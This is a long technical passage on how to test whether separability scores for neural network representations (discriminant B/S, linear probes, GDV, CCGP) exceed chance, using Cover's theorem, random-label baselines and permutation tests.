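A commenter on *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* noted that the original plots would put mammals in the expected corner for any nested word lists, because the same words had defined the axes. A commenter on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* suspected that ChatGPT's "random" words might not be random enough, and reported drawing tokens directly from Gemma's vocabulary instead. These tokens also formed simplices, but the corners lay closer to the centre than those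 of the animal categories, so the size of the simplices may have carried information that their shape did not.

### Park's reply and the new controls

In reply, Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines but disputed one of the critics' examples. The critics had presented a plot as showing that the vector for sadness was perpendicular to the difference between sadness and joy, and objected that opposites should point in opposite directions. According to Park, the plot never used a vector for joy. When Park estimated one from the critics' own word lists, the cosine of the supposed right angle was 0.68. The cosine between sadness and joy was 0.22, so those two vectors were neither perpendicular nor opposed.

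In one of several controls in later versions of the paper, Park and colleagues replaced each concept's parent in the hierarchy with a randomly chosen concept. The cosine moved far from zero, which they take as evidence that the right angles are more than a by-product of high dimension.

This control is weaker than it looks, because the high-dimensional explanation also predicts a cosine far from zero. Unrelated vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. If a child vector c and a random parent p are exactly perpendicular, then (c − p) · p = −|p|², and if they are also equally long, the cosine between c − p and p is −0.71.

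Shuffling the unembeddings among the words is more informative. It keeps the word lists nested but gives every word a vector unrelated to its meaning. The right angles were still there after the shuffle, and the paper accepts that nested lists alone can produce them. Its explanation uses averages much as the blegg example does.

Park and colleagues then estimated each concept from its own random 70% of words, so that a child's sample was no longer entirely contained in its parent's. The cosines stayed near zero with the real unembeddings but moved to around −0.2 with the shuffled ones, which is about what chance would give. If the shuffled vectors are perpendicular and equally long, and each concept's vector is a plain average of its sampled words, the expected cosine is −0.24 when the child has half of the parent's words and −0.16 when it has a quarter. Something other than the nesting of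 the lists must therefore keep the real unembeddings' cosines near zero.

The most convincing control uses held-out words. Park and colleagues fitted each vector to 70% of a concept's words and measured the projections of the other 30%, on a scale where members of the concept should score 1 and other words 0. The words used in the fit average exactly 1 whatever the list contains, because step 3 sets the vector's length to ensure this, so their score is not evidence of learned structure. The held-out words also scored close to 1 for most concepts, but close to 0 after the shuffle. Most of these directions therefore worked on new words, unlike the reading network's CDA direction.

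The shuffle also removed the similarity between sibling concepts, such as mammal and bird. Nested lists cannot explain that similarity, because neither list contains the other. Together with the held-out scores, this result is good evidence that words with related meanings share directions in Gemma's unembeddings. The simplices add no further evidence, and the right angles add some only where the samples are no longer nested. The right angles also disappear without whitening.

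None of this directly concerns hidden layers. Park and colleagues say that their whitening method works only for the final layer, and they leave the geometry of the internal layers open.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) finds that the hierarchical geometry is real and robust but need not come from exactly perpendicular concept directions. It attributes the geometry to how often words appear near one another in text. The paper applies PCA to the vectors of words from branches of WordNet, first in word2vec, a much simpler model of word meaning, and then in large language models. The earlier principal components separate broad categories, and the later ones separate finer categories. PCA uses no labels, so this pattern can't result from fitting directions to labels.

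## How high does a random grouping score?

Bullinaria's random groups scored 0.61 on the 511 training points. Whether that is high depends on what random groups score on average. For two groups, this average is determined only by the numbers of points and dimensions.

For example, four points on a line at 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be divided into two groups of two in three ways. Grouping 1 with 2 gives B/S = 0.8, grouping 1 with 3 gives 0.2, and grouping 1 with 4 gives 0, so the average is 1/3. Moving the last point from 4 to 100 changes the scores to about 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, but the average is still 1/3.

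In general, if n points vary in p independent directions, and p is below n − 1, the average B/S over all shuffles of the labels is exactly p/(n − 1). Here p is the rank of the activations after subtracting their overall mean. With enough points, p usually equals the number of hidden units.

### Why the average is p/(n − 1)

Because B/S for two groups is also the R² of the labels regressed on the activations, it can be computed as a projection:

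1. Give the points in one group the label 1 and the others 0, then subtract the mean label. The result is a list y of n numbers that sum to zero. All such lists together form a space of n − 1 dimensions.
2. Each hidden unit also supplies a list of n numbers, one per point, which sum to zero after centring. The weighted sums of these lists fill a flat p-dimensional region inside the same space.
3. The best weighted sum is the point of that region closest to y, which is the perpendicular projection Py. B/S is |Py|²/|y|².
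4. Shuffling the labels moves y around without favouring any direction. Averaged over all shuffles, each of n − 1 perpendicular directions holds an equal share of |y|². The region has p of them, so it captures p/(n − 1) on average.

The argument does not depend on the shape of the cloud, the correlations between units or the sizes of the groups. Once p reaches n − 1, the region fills the whole space, and every grouping scores exactly 1. This happened in Bullinaria's first test, which had 160 points and 300 units.

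Individual shuffles scatter around the average. If the activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the score of a random grouping follows the distribution Beta(p/2, (n − p − 1)/2), which has mean p/(n − 1) and variance

2p(n − 1 − p) / [(n − 1)²(n + 1)].

The units may be correlated or have very different variances, since any invertible linear transformation of the data leaves scores of this kind unchanged, as *Canonical correlation coefficients of high-dimensional Gaussian vectors* (2017) notes. The average given for the score is exact, but the score's variance is only a guide because real activations are not Gaussian.

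### Cover's theorem

In *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, Cover (1965) used a counting argument to find how often random groups separate perfectly, which the formula for B/S does not give. His theorem applies to points in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line in a plane, or that no p + 1 lie on a common hyperplane in p dimensions.

The four corners of a square have 2⁴ = 16 possible labellings with two labels, if one counts those that put every corner in the same group. A straight line can separate 14 of them. The two exceptions pair each corner with the one diagonally opposite. In general, the number of separable labellings is

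C(n, p) = 2 × [(n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose p)],

which for the square is 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. Dividing by 2ⁿ gives the probability that a random labelling is separable:

P(Binomial(n − 1, ½) ≤ p).

This is the probability of getting at most p heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin.

The proof adds points one at a time. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short version:

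1. Take a separable labelling of n points and add another point.
2. If no separating boundary can pass through the new point, only one label for it keeps the groups separable. If some boundary can, a tiny nudge puts the point on either side, so both labels work.
3. Forcing the boundary through a fixed point uses up one degree of freedom. The labellings that allow this are therefore as numerous as the separable labellings of n points in p − 1 dimensions.
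4. So C(n + 1, p) = C(n, p) + C(n, p − 1). This is the rule that generates Pascal's triangle, which is where the binomial coefficients come from.

The result is much older than neural networks. Cover and Efron trace an equivalent theorem about how planes divide space to Steiner, who proved it in two and three dimensions in 1826, and to Schläfli, who extended it to higher dimensions.

The probability is exactly one half at n = 2(p + 1), because at most p heads in 2p + 1 tosses is as likely as at most p tails. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, describes this as a capacity of two random patterns per adjustable weight. A boundary in p dimensions has p + 1 weights, one for each dimension and one for the cutoff.

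In high dimensions the change is abrupt. With p = 300, a random labelling is separable about 99% of the time for 550 points, 50% for 602 and 3% for 650. *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) treats this capacity as a strength, since in enough dimensions a single linear boundary becomes a nearly universal classifier. For someone trying to find out what a network has learned, it is a nuisance. (The paper also puts the safe limit for near-certain separation at twice as many points as dimensions, where the true figure is only about half.)

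Cover's labellings come from coin tosses, so the two groups are usually about equal. Unequal groups are easier to separate. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) studies logistic regression, a standard classifier whose best-fitting weights do not exist when the groups are separable. It recovers Cover's threshold of p/n = 0.5 for random equal groups, but the threshold drops to 0.255 for a 90/10 split. With 300 hidden units, a random 90/10 split can therefore be separated with up to about 1,180 points, almost twice as many as an equal split. The average B/S is the same for both splits.

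Cover also considered where a new point would fall, calling it ambiguous if two boundaries that both separate the existing points would put it in different groups. For a random separable grouping of 511 points in 300 dimensions, his formula gives a new point a more than 99.99% chance of being ambiguous, so finding a boundary that separates the existing points almost never settles which group the new one belongs to.

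### Three regimes

Together, the two formulas divide the possible sample sizes into three ranges.

| Number of points | Average B/S of random groupings | Perfect separation of random groupings |
|---|---|---|
| Up to p + 1 | 1 | Always |
| Between p + 1 and 2(p + 1) | From nearly 1 down to about ½ | More often than not, and almost always away from the upper limit |
| Above 2(p + 1) | Below ½, shrinking in proportion to 1/n | Less than half the time, and soon practically never |

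The middle range is the easiest to misread. A boundary that separates the random groups almost always still exists, but the points outnumber the dimensions, so the equations no longer guarantee a perfect fit and CDA stops returning a score of 1 for random labels. An analyst could reasonably take the lower score to mean that there are enough data, but CDA misses the boundary only because it maximises B/S instead of searching for a separating boundary.

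The gap between the two goals can be large. With 511 points in 300 dimensions, the CDA direction for a typical random grouping leaves about 12% of the points (roughly 60) on the wrong side. An adjustment like Bullinaria's can then correct all of them.

With more than 2(p + 1) points, perfect separation quickly becomes good evidence against a random labelling. A high B/S needs more points to become informative. With ten times as many points as dimensions, random groups practically never separate perfectly, but their B/S is still about 0.1.

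### The reading network's chance level

Bullinaria did not calculate a chance level, but one can be calculated from his figures. The table assumes that the activations have full rank and are in general position, and its standard deviations come from the Gaussian formula.

| Points | Hidden units | Average B/S | Standard deviation | Random groups separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 300 | 1 | 0 | Always |
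| 511 | 300 | 0.588 | 0.031 | All but about 3 times in 100,000 |
| 511 | 30 | 0.059 | 0.015 | Practically never |
| 14,766 | 300 | 0.020 | 0.002 | Practically never |

His random score of 0.61 is within one standard deviation of the expected 0.588, so neither his shuffle nor his network was unusual. Replacing the activations with random values would have given about the same score. The 511 training points were also almost certain to separate perfectly into random groups.

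The formulas also explain why he could not separate random groups with 30 hidden units. At that size, a random grouping of 62 points can be separated with probability one half, and for 511 points the probability is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The calculation doesn't include how many units the task needs, so spare units count the same as any others.

The true groups' score of 0.98 is almost 13 standard deviations above the chance average, so luck can't explain it. Luck does inflate it, though. The usual correction, known to statisticians as adjusted R², rescales the score so that the chance average becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

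adjusted B/S = 1 − (1 − B/S)(n − 1)/(n − 1 − p).

For the true groups, the corrected score is 1 − 0.02 × 510/210, or about 0.95. The random score of 0.61 falls to 0.05. On the 14,766 generated words, the correction barely changes the true groups' score of 0.83, because there are far more words than the 300 dimensions.

The adjusted score estimates how well the best possible direction would do, not the one CDA found. Under the usual regression assumptions, the direction CDA found would explain about 0.88 of the variance in the labels of new words drawn in the same way, and would put nearly all of those words on the correct side. Yet Bullinaria reports that it failed on new words, so chance fitting among 511 independent points is not enough to explain the failure. Many of the new words were invented and may have differed from the training words, or the training words may have carried less independent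 information than their number suggests.

### A language model with 4,096 dimensions

The problem in Bullinaria's first test recurs with large language models. Suppose a researcher records the activations of a 4,096-unit layer on 1,000 prompts, half of them true statements and half false. If the activation vectors are in general position, the true and false statements separate perfectly, with B/S = 1. The same holds for all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings of the prompts, including arbitrary ones such as a split by the alphabetical order of their second letters.

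The average score of random groups falls slowly as prompts are added. With 5,000 prompts, random groups of about equal size still average 0.82 and practically always separate. With 8,194, they separate about half the time. With 10,000, they practically never separate but still average 0.41. Lowering the average to 0.05 takes about 82,000 prompts.

### More than two groups

With more than two groups, the eigenvalues from CDA are squared canonical correlations. Canonical correlation analysis finds the pair of weighted sums, one from each of two sets of variables, that correlate most strongly. Here the activations are one set and group membership is the other.

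*Canonical Correlation Analysis* (Bykhovskaya and Gorin, 2024) shows that the squared correlations are the eigenvalues of a product of two projections, PQ. Here P projects onto the p dimensions of the activations, and Q projects onto the G − 1 dimensions that the group labels span. The average of Q over all shuffles weights the n − 1 available dimensions equally, so the eigenvalues of PQ add up to p(G − 1)/(n − 1) on average. If p is at least G − 1, this total is divided among G − 1 eigenvalues, so their average is again p/(n − 1).

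Researchers usually report the largest eigenvalue, however, and that one is higher than the average even when the labels are random. Wachter worked out the limiting spread in 1980. As *Alternative asymptotics for cointegration tests in large VARs* (2016) explains, his result describes the squared correlations between two independent sets of Gaussian noise when both sets of variables grow in proportion to the sample. With c₁ = p/(n − 1) and c₂ = (G − 1)/(n − 1), the upper edge λ, in the form given by *Spurious Information in Large Markets* (2026), satisfies

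1 − λ = (√((1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)) − √(c₁c₂))².

Wiles and Ollila had 100 scenes, 20 hidden units and ten groups. For those sizes, the average eigenvalue under random labels is p/(n − 1) = 0.20, and the upper edge is 0.49. The edge is a limit for large samples. With 100 points, the largest eigenvalue is typically lower, around 0.43, which is still about twice the average.

A real difference between groups can be too weak to raise the top score above Wachter's edge. *High-Dimensional Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2023) describes a threshold for the true squared correlation. The largest sample value separates from the noise only when the true value exceeds this threshold, and otherwise stays near the edge. For 100 points, 20 units and ten groups, the threshold is about 0.16, if the Gaussian theory carries over to group labels. A real distinction that accounts for 10% of the variance along its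 best direction would then give a top score similar to that of a random grouping.

One can also compare all the eigenvalues at once with Wachter's distribution. *Alternative asymptotics for cointegration tests in large VARs* recommends plotting the observed quantiles against the theoretical ones, which should give a 45-degree line if the data are only noise. This works best with many groups, since ten groups give only nine points to plot.

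Perfect separation also becomes easier with more groups. Separating one of ten equal groups from the other nine is a 90/10 split, so Candès and Sur's threshold of 0.255 dimensions per point applies. With 1,000 points in 300 dimensions, each of ten equal random groups would typically separate perfectly from the rest, whereas two equal random groups almost never would.

### Counting points and dimensions

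The formulas are accurate only with the right values of n and p, and the obvious counts can be badly wrong.

Suppose a researcher collects 50 words in 20 sentences each and labels every word as concrete or abstract. This gives 1,000 activation vectors. With 30 dimensions, the chance level appears to be 30/999, or 0.03. But all 20 vectors for a word share its label. If the sentence made no difference to the activations, there would be only 50 distinct points, each counted 20 times, and randomly labeling the words would give an average score of 30/49, or 0.61. The two groups would also be linearly separable about 96% of the time. In practice the sentence does change the activations, so the chance level lies between 0.03 and 0.61. Shuffling the 1,000 labels individually would not correct for this, because it would put vectors for the same word in different groups, which the real labels never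 do.

Related points produce a milder version of the same effect. Bullinaria's cluster analysis put "bind", "find", "kind" and "mind" close together, and all four have a long "i". Labels that follow such families are easier to fit than labels assigned to words individually.

This might affect his 14,766 generated words more than you would expect from such a large sample, because they share only 4 × 58 × 2 = 464 endings from the vowel onwards. If the opening consonants had no effect on the hidden layer, and each ending had a random label, the average score would be about 300/463, or 0.65, instead of 0.02. The opening consonants surely have some effect, so 0.65 is an extreme case. But if the sound of the vowel depends mostly on the ending, 0.02 is too low a baseline for labels based on that sound.

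The number of units can also overstate the number of dimensions, p. A layer made of ten copies each of 30 distinct units would have 300 units but p = 30, so its chance level would be that of a 30-unit layer. Bullinaria's argument about spare units is right to the extent that they make random groups easier to separate only if they add variation of their own, which he called noise.

CDA can put a large weight on a unit whose activation barely varies, so a direction with a thousandth of a percent of the variance allows as much accidental fitting as the first principal component. A layer whose variance is concentrated in a few directions therefore has the same chance level as one whose variance is spread evenly, unless the small directions have no variance at all or the software discards them.

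A common remedy is to discard dimensions by running PCA first and keeping only k components, which replaces p with k in the formula. Keeping 20 components would lower the chance level for the 511 training points from 0.59 to 0.04. The formula still applies because PCA ignores the labels. If the researcher tries several values of k and reports the highest score, the labels have influenced the choice of k and the formula no longer applies. PCA can also discard a real difference, as it would in the earlier eight-point example.

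Regularisation shrinks the small directions instead of removing them. A common form, called ridge, adds a constant α to each diagonal entry of S before maximising the ratio. The average of this regularised score under shuffled labels is the effective number of dimensions divided by n − 1, where

effective number of dimensions = Σ_j s_j/(s_j + α)

and the s_j are the eigenvalues of S. With eigenvalues of 100, 10 and 1 and α = 10, the three dimensions contribute 0.91, 0.50 and 0.09, so they count as 1.5. A larger α lowers the chance level further but also shrinks the score of any real difference.

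### Sample-size rules and spurious groups

Engineers had published warnings about this long before Bullinaria's study. Sammon, Foley and Proctor (1970), in *Considerations of dimensionality versus sample size*, pointed out that a classifier's error rate on its own design data rises as the sample grows relative to the number of features, because more points leave less room for accidental fitting. They considered ratios of sample size to features above 3 generally tolerable and above 10 generally adequate.

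Foley (1972), in *Considerations of sample and feature size*, derived the error rate for two Gaussian groups and found that the error on the design data is an extremely biased estimate of the true error when each group has fewer than three points per dimension. Bullinaria's training set had between 0.8 and 0.9. Even at Foley's minimum of three, two equal groups have a chance B/S of about 0.17, and the CDA direction would put about 67% of randomly labelled points on the correct side.

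Biologists who compare the shapes of bones and faces have the same problem, because their scans produce hundreds of coordinates for a modest number of specimens. Mitteroecker and Schaefer (2022), in *Thirty years of geometric morphometrics*, analysed the faces of 100 male and 100 female adolescents and randomly divided the females into two groups of 50. The two female groups overlapped, as random groups should, in a CDA on the first four principal components, but separated strongly in a CDA on the first 100. Some separation was unavoidable with 100 components because, by Cover's theorem, 100 points in general position in 100 dimensions are linearly separable under any labelling. Mitteroecker and Schaefer recommend at least five to ten times as many cases as variables, which corresponds to a chance level between about 0.2 and 0.1.

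Some of these biologists had turned to between-group PCA, which applies PCA to the group means and projects every point onto those directions. It doesn't divide by the within-group scatter, so it works even with more variables than specimens. Cardini, O'Higgins and Rohlf (2019), in *Seeing distinct groups where there are none*, showed that it produces spurious groups too. Random groups have slightly different means in every dimension, and the method collects these differences into G − 1 directions, which contain only a small part of the scatter within the groups.

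For groups of equal size and uncorrelated variables with equal variances, Cardini and colleagues derived the share of the plotted variance that lies between random groups as

p/(p + n − G).

Their simulations divided 120 points into three groups with no real differences between them. The formula gives a score of 0.09 for 12 variables, 0.51 for 120 and 0.75 for 360, and in the plots the groups looked further apart as variables were added. CDA would do worse, reaching a score of 1 once there were 119 variables. *An Exploration of Pathologies of Multilevel Principal Components Analysis* found that the spurious differences shrink as each group gets larger, but notes that studies based on facial scans often have only tens of subjects.

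Correlations between variables reduce the false separation in between-group PCA. Cardini and colleagues repeated the simulations with the covariances of real bones. The false separation was weaker for marmot jaws, where 10 principal components carried 90% of the variance, than for vervet monkey skulls, where it took 56. Correlations don't help with CDA, because it rescales the directions of high and low variance so that they count equally.

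## Which other separability measures have the same weakness?

Random groups can score highly on B/S because CDA uses the labels to choose its direction. Other measures fitted to the labels have the same problem. Unfitted measures avoid it, but they can fail to detect a distinction that the network represents.

### Measures that search for a boundary

The most common fitted measure is the training accuracy of a linear probe. Below Cover's threshold, a linear boundary almost always separates random groups of equal size, so a probe that finds such a boundary reaches a training accuracy of 1 on nearly any labels.

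Above the threshold, accuracy on random groups falls slowly as the number of points per dimension grows. For a least-squares probe and groups of equal size, accuracy is roughly Φ(√(r/(1 − r))), where r = p/(n − 1) and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 63% with ten points per dimension and 54% with a hundred. Perfect scores become rare much sooner. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) proves that at any fixed ratio above two points per dimension, the probability that a random grouping is separable shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions, however the points are arranged.

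A stricter measure comes from Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*. Take a target group A and a competing group B, and consider only boundaries that keep every point of A on one side. Some points of B may end up on that side too. If m is the smallest number of such intruders that any boundary allows, the directional linear separability measure is

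s(A, B) = 1 − m/|A|.

Suppose A = {1, 2} and B = {0, 3} on a line. A cutoff that keeps both points of A must also keep one point of B, so s(A, B) = 0.5. A cutoff that keeps both points of B keeps every point, so s(B, A) = 0. The measure can also be negative, if the cutoff keeps more points from the other group than there are in the target group.

The measure is very sensitive to strays. In the earlier example with a hundred points per group and one stray in each, the best cutoff classifies 99% of the points correctly, but the directional measure is 0. Even so, random groups below Cover's threshold almost always get the top score, because they are almost always linearly separable. Wei and colleagues prove that the measure equals the accuracy of the best linear classifier exactly when the groups are separable, and both are then 1.

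The measure also stays the same under any injective affine map, which multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant without mapping two different points to the same point. Every boundary before such a map has a counterpart after it, with the same points on each side. A wider linear layer can therefore make groups more separable only when combined with a nonlinear activation function.

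Wei and colleagues tested whether each of a dataset's 200 classes could be separated from all the others in a vision transformer, a type of image-recognition network. Their search can prove that a class is separable but not that it is inseparable, so the counts are lower bounds. In most blocks of the untrained network, the search found 16 to 47 separable classes before the activation function and 101 to 111 after it. In the trained network, it found 177 after the activation function in every block.

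Chance alone probably doesn't explain the untrained result. Each class has 500 of the 100,000 training images. For a split this uneven, the threshold in Candès and Sur's theory is about 0.03 dimensions per point, so separating 500 random images from the rest would take roughly 3,000 dimensions. The standard version of this network has only 1,536 units at that stage. Images of the same class presumably resemble one another enough to separate more easily than random ones, even before training. The measure would be 1 whether the separation came from chance or from this resemblance.

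Zhang and colleagues propose another fitted measure. It takes every pair with one point from each group and finds the direction that orders the largest share of pairs correctly. That share is 1 exactly when the groups are separable. The exact maximum is NP-hard to compute, so they also define a version with a simple formula. For groups of equal size, this version equals 2r/(1 + r) of its maximum, where r is B/S. It is therefore the discriminant score on another scale, and a random score of 0.61 becomes 0.76. They criticise Fisher's ratio as sensitive to outliers, but this version must be just as sensitive.

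### Measures that only compare distances

The generalized discrimination value (GDV) of Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2019), in *How deep is deep enough?*, involves no search:

1. Rescale each hidden unit to have mean 0 and standard deviation ½.
2. Find the mean distance between points in the same group, averaged over the groups.
3. Find the mean distance between points in different groups, averaged over the pairs of groups.
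4. Subtract the second mean from the first and divide by √p.

A lower GDV means better separation. Two groups of equal size score −1 if each shrinks to a single point and the two points differ on every unit. Schilling and colleagues give two examples with clusters centred on (0, 0) and (1, 1). The GDV is −0.72 when each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.2, and −0.14 when the standard deviation is 1 and the clusters overlap.

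Shuffling the labels makes every pair of points equally likely to fall within a group. The mean within-group and between-group distances then have the same expected value, so the average GDV of random groups is exactly 0 for any number of points and dimensions. For the points 1, 2, 3 and 4, whose three groupings had an average B/S of 1/3, the GDVs are −0.45, 0.22 and 0.22, which average 0 apart from rounding.

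Analysts often judge clusters by the silhouette score, an older measure. For each point, a is the mean distance to the other members of its group, and b is the mean distance to the members of the nearest other group. The point's score is (b − a)/max(a, b), and the silhouette score is the average over all points. It is close to 1 when groups are compact and far apart. With two random groups, a and b are both averages over random samples of the same points, so the score is close to 0. With more random groups, the score tends to be slightly negative because b is the smallest of several averages.

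A third option is to use the scatter matrices without choosing a direction. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) reverses the usual probe by predicting the activations from the property, and reports the share of the activations' total variance that the prediction explains. For group labels, this share is tr(B)/tr(S). With two groups, random labels explain an average of 1/(n − 1) of each unit's variance, so the whole measure also averages 1/(n − 1), however many units there are. For Bullinaria's 511 training points, that is 0.002 instead of 0.59.

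### A distinction hidden among noisy units

Distances add up differences across all the units, so a distinction in one unit can have little effect on the total. Suppose a layer has 100 units with equal variance. One unit has one value for group A and another for group B, and the other 99 contain independent noise. After the GDV's rescaling, the informative unit adds 1 to the squared distance between points in different groups and nothing within a group. Each noisy unit adds about 0.5 in both cases. The typical distance is therefore √49.5 = 7.04 within groups and √50.5 = 7.11 between them, and the GDV is about −0.007. Although one unit represents the distinction perfectly, anyone judging this value on a scale from 0 to −1 would conclude that the layer doesn't represent it.

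With 100 points, the GDV of shuffled labels would typically vary by about 0.001, so a GDV of −0.007, though close to zero, would still clearly reveal the distinction. B/S, the fitted score, would be 1 for the true labels and for every shuffle, so its perfect value would not be evidence of the distinction.

Correlated units cause a worse problem. In the eight-point example, the groups differ only along the low-variance direction, and the GDV is +0.04, although separated groups should score below zero. Rescaling each unit separately doesn't help, because that direction is a combination of the two units.

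| Measure | Random groups (511 points, 300 dimensions) | The eight points | One informative unit in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B/S along the best direction | 0.59 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Training accuracy of the best boundary | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Directional measure | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| tr(B)/tr(S) | 0.002 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Silhouette | about 0 | −0.03 | 0.01 |
| GDV (lower is better) | 0 | +0.04 | −0.007 |

*Hidden Classification Layers* (2023) uses the GDV to compare image classifiers and gives −1 as the value for perfectly separable classes. The eight points show that "perfectly separable" can't mean linearly separable here.

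The GDV also depends on the coordinates. Schilling and colleagues applied random linear maps to 10,000 artificial datasets, and the GDV changed by up to about 0.1 in either direction. The average GDV of the datasets was only −0.115. Any of these maps that was invertible would have left B/S unchanged.

In the image classifiers they trained, the GDV on test images fell to about −0.4 for handwritten digits, −0.3 for pictures of clothing and −0.1 for CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-10, the GDV was lower on training images than on test images in every layer. With an unfitted measure, the analyst doesn't search for a direction, but the network's weights have still been fitted to the training labels.

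Kutluozen and colleagues treat a low share of explained variance as a finding in itself. In a simulation, they passed two underlying coordinates through fixed cosine functions and then through a small network. Once an untrained network had about 100 units, a linear probe recovered the coordinates almost perfectly from its activations, even though the coordinates explained only about 20% of the variance in those activations. In networks of 1,024 units trained to output the coordinates, the coordinates explained 78% of the variance, or 99% with weight decay, and the probe did equally well in both. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence of how much of the layer's activity concerns the property. But a low share doesn't prove that the property is absent, and they note that a property encoded along a curve would also score low.

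### Shattering dimensionality

Neuroscientists have a measure for the separability of arbitrary groups. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) defines shattering dimensionality as the accuracy of a linear decoder (the neuroscience term for a probe), averaged over every way of dividing a set of experimental conditions in half. A high value means that a linear readout could produce many different responses from the same activity. The measure resembles an earlier one from *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and Warden, 2013).

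Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons in two monkeys. The monkeys saw one of four images and had to release or hold a button. The task switched between two contexts without warning, and each switch reversed the correct responses. Four images in two contexts gave eight conditions, which can be divided into two sets of four in 35 ways. Three of these divisions match the variables of interest (context, reward and action), and most of the others have no obvious meaning.

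The shattering dimensionality in the three brain areas was between 0.70 and 0.75 before the image appeared and 0.88 or 0.89 afterwards. Chance is 0.5 because the decoder is tested on trials it was not trained on.

In seven or more dimensions, a flat boundary can split eight points in general position into two groups of four in all 35 possible ways, and the monkeys had hundreds of recorded neurons. A value below 1 therefore mainly reflects variation from trial to trial. The value also depends on how the conditions are arranged. If the eight conditions were the corners of a box, with one axis each for context, reward and action, a flat boundary could make only 7 of the 35 divisions. The measured values were higher than those for any of the simulated boxes that Bernardi and colleagues built to match their data.

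On this view, Bullinaria's random groups show how many different distinctions a later layer could read from the hidden units. But his network always produces the same activations for the same word in the same position. If each word counts as a condition, there are no repeated trials to test the decoder on, and the result mostly reflects the number of points and dimensions.

### Cross-condition generalisation

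Their companion measure, cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP), measures how well a boundary learned in some conditions works in others. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* explains it with red and blue triangles and circles. A decoder learns to tell the shapes apart using only the red ones, and its accuracy on the blue ones is the CCGP for shape.

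If the four stimuli form a square in activation space, with shape along one side and colour along the other, a decoder trained to tell the red shapes apart also works on the blue ones. If each stimulus instead activates its own unit, any grouping of the four is linearly separable. But the decoder trained on red shapes performs at chance on blue ones, because it compares two units that are both inactive for blue shapes.

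A decoder identified the context with about 90% accuracy on held-out trials both in the monkeys' dorsolateral prefrontal cortex after the image appeared and in their anterior cingulate cortex before it appeared. But cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP), which tests a decoder on conditions left out of its training, was at chance for context in the prefrontal cortex and about 0.8 in the cingulate cortex. Ordinary held-out accuracy would miss this difference, because its training data include examples from every condition.

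CCGP was also more closely related to behaviour than ordinary decoding accuracy was. CCGP for the context variable was 0.07 to 0.11 lower when the monkeys made mistakes, depending on the area, and each drop was statistically significant. Decoding accuracy showed no significant drop. A measure of clustering would have found context in abstract form only in the hippocampus, whereas CCGP found it in all three areas before the image appeared.

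In the clearest test for artificial networks, Bernardi and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was above 4. In the last hidden layer, a linear decoder could recover all 35 divisions of the digits almost perfectly, with a shattering dimensionality of 0.96. Only the two divisions that the network had learned to report had a CCGP significantly above chance.

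The chance range for cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) was set by moving the conditions to random positions while keeping the variation within each one. This is a stricter comparison than shuffling trials because ordinary decoding is still possible with the random arrangement.

A related measure, the parallelism score, compares the directions between pairs of conditions. For the coloured shapes, it is the cosine of the angle between the triangle-to-circle direction in red and the same direction in blue. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) finds that, under mild assumptions, this cosine strongly predicts how a probe's error changes when the probe is applied to a new condition. With eight conditions, the score takes the best of 24 possible pairings, so even random arrangements can score slightly above zero. Parallel directions also don't guarantee a high CCGP. For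 example, CCGP can be low if the test conditions lie much closer together than the training ones.

In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) gave Llama and Qwen models a text version of the monkeys' task, with made-up words in place of images. Fine-tuning on sequences from the task raised the parallelism score by about 33% and CCGP by about 13%. Learning can have a similar effect in animals. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, a context decoder trained on one set of stimuli worked on another by the end of learning.

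CCGP can also fall below chance. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* trained a decoder to tell from brain activity whether a player was on the left or right of a screen. The decoder scored 0.73 when tested on the position of the prey the player chose to chase, and 0.32 on the position of the other prey. A score that far below 0.5 means that the same direction still separates left from right, but with the labels swapped.

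CCGP requires a second variable to divide the data. In the reading network, one could fit the direction for long and short "i" on words without a final "e" and test it on words with one. A high score would show that the direction doesn't depend on that letter, but not that training created it. In Kutluozen and colleagues' simulation, untrained networks did worse than trained ones on data outside the probe's training distribution, but untrained networks that were wide enough did almost as well.

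## How can a score be tested against chance?

For two groups and plain CDA, the average score for random groupings is p/(n − 1). Most real analyses also add regularisation, drop dimensions, compare layers or use probes with their own hidden units, and no simple formula gives the chance score for the whole procedure. A permutation test estimates it by running the same procedure on shuffled labels.

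### The permutation test

1. Run the analysis on the true labels and record the score.
2. Shuffle the labels among the points, which keeps the group sizes the same.
3. Run the whole analysis again on the shuffled labels, including every choice that depended on the labels or the scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. Compute

p-value = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the true one) / (number of shuffles + 1).

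The p-value estimates how often labels unrelated to the activations would score at least as high as the true labels. Adding the 1s counts the true labelling as one of the possible labellings. Without them, the p-value could be zero, which no finite number of shuffles can justify.

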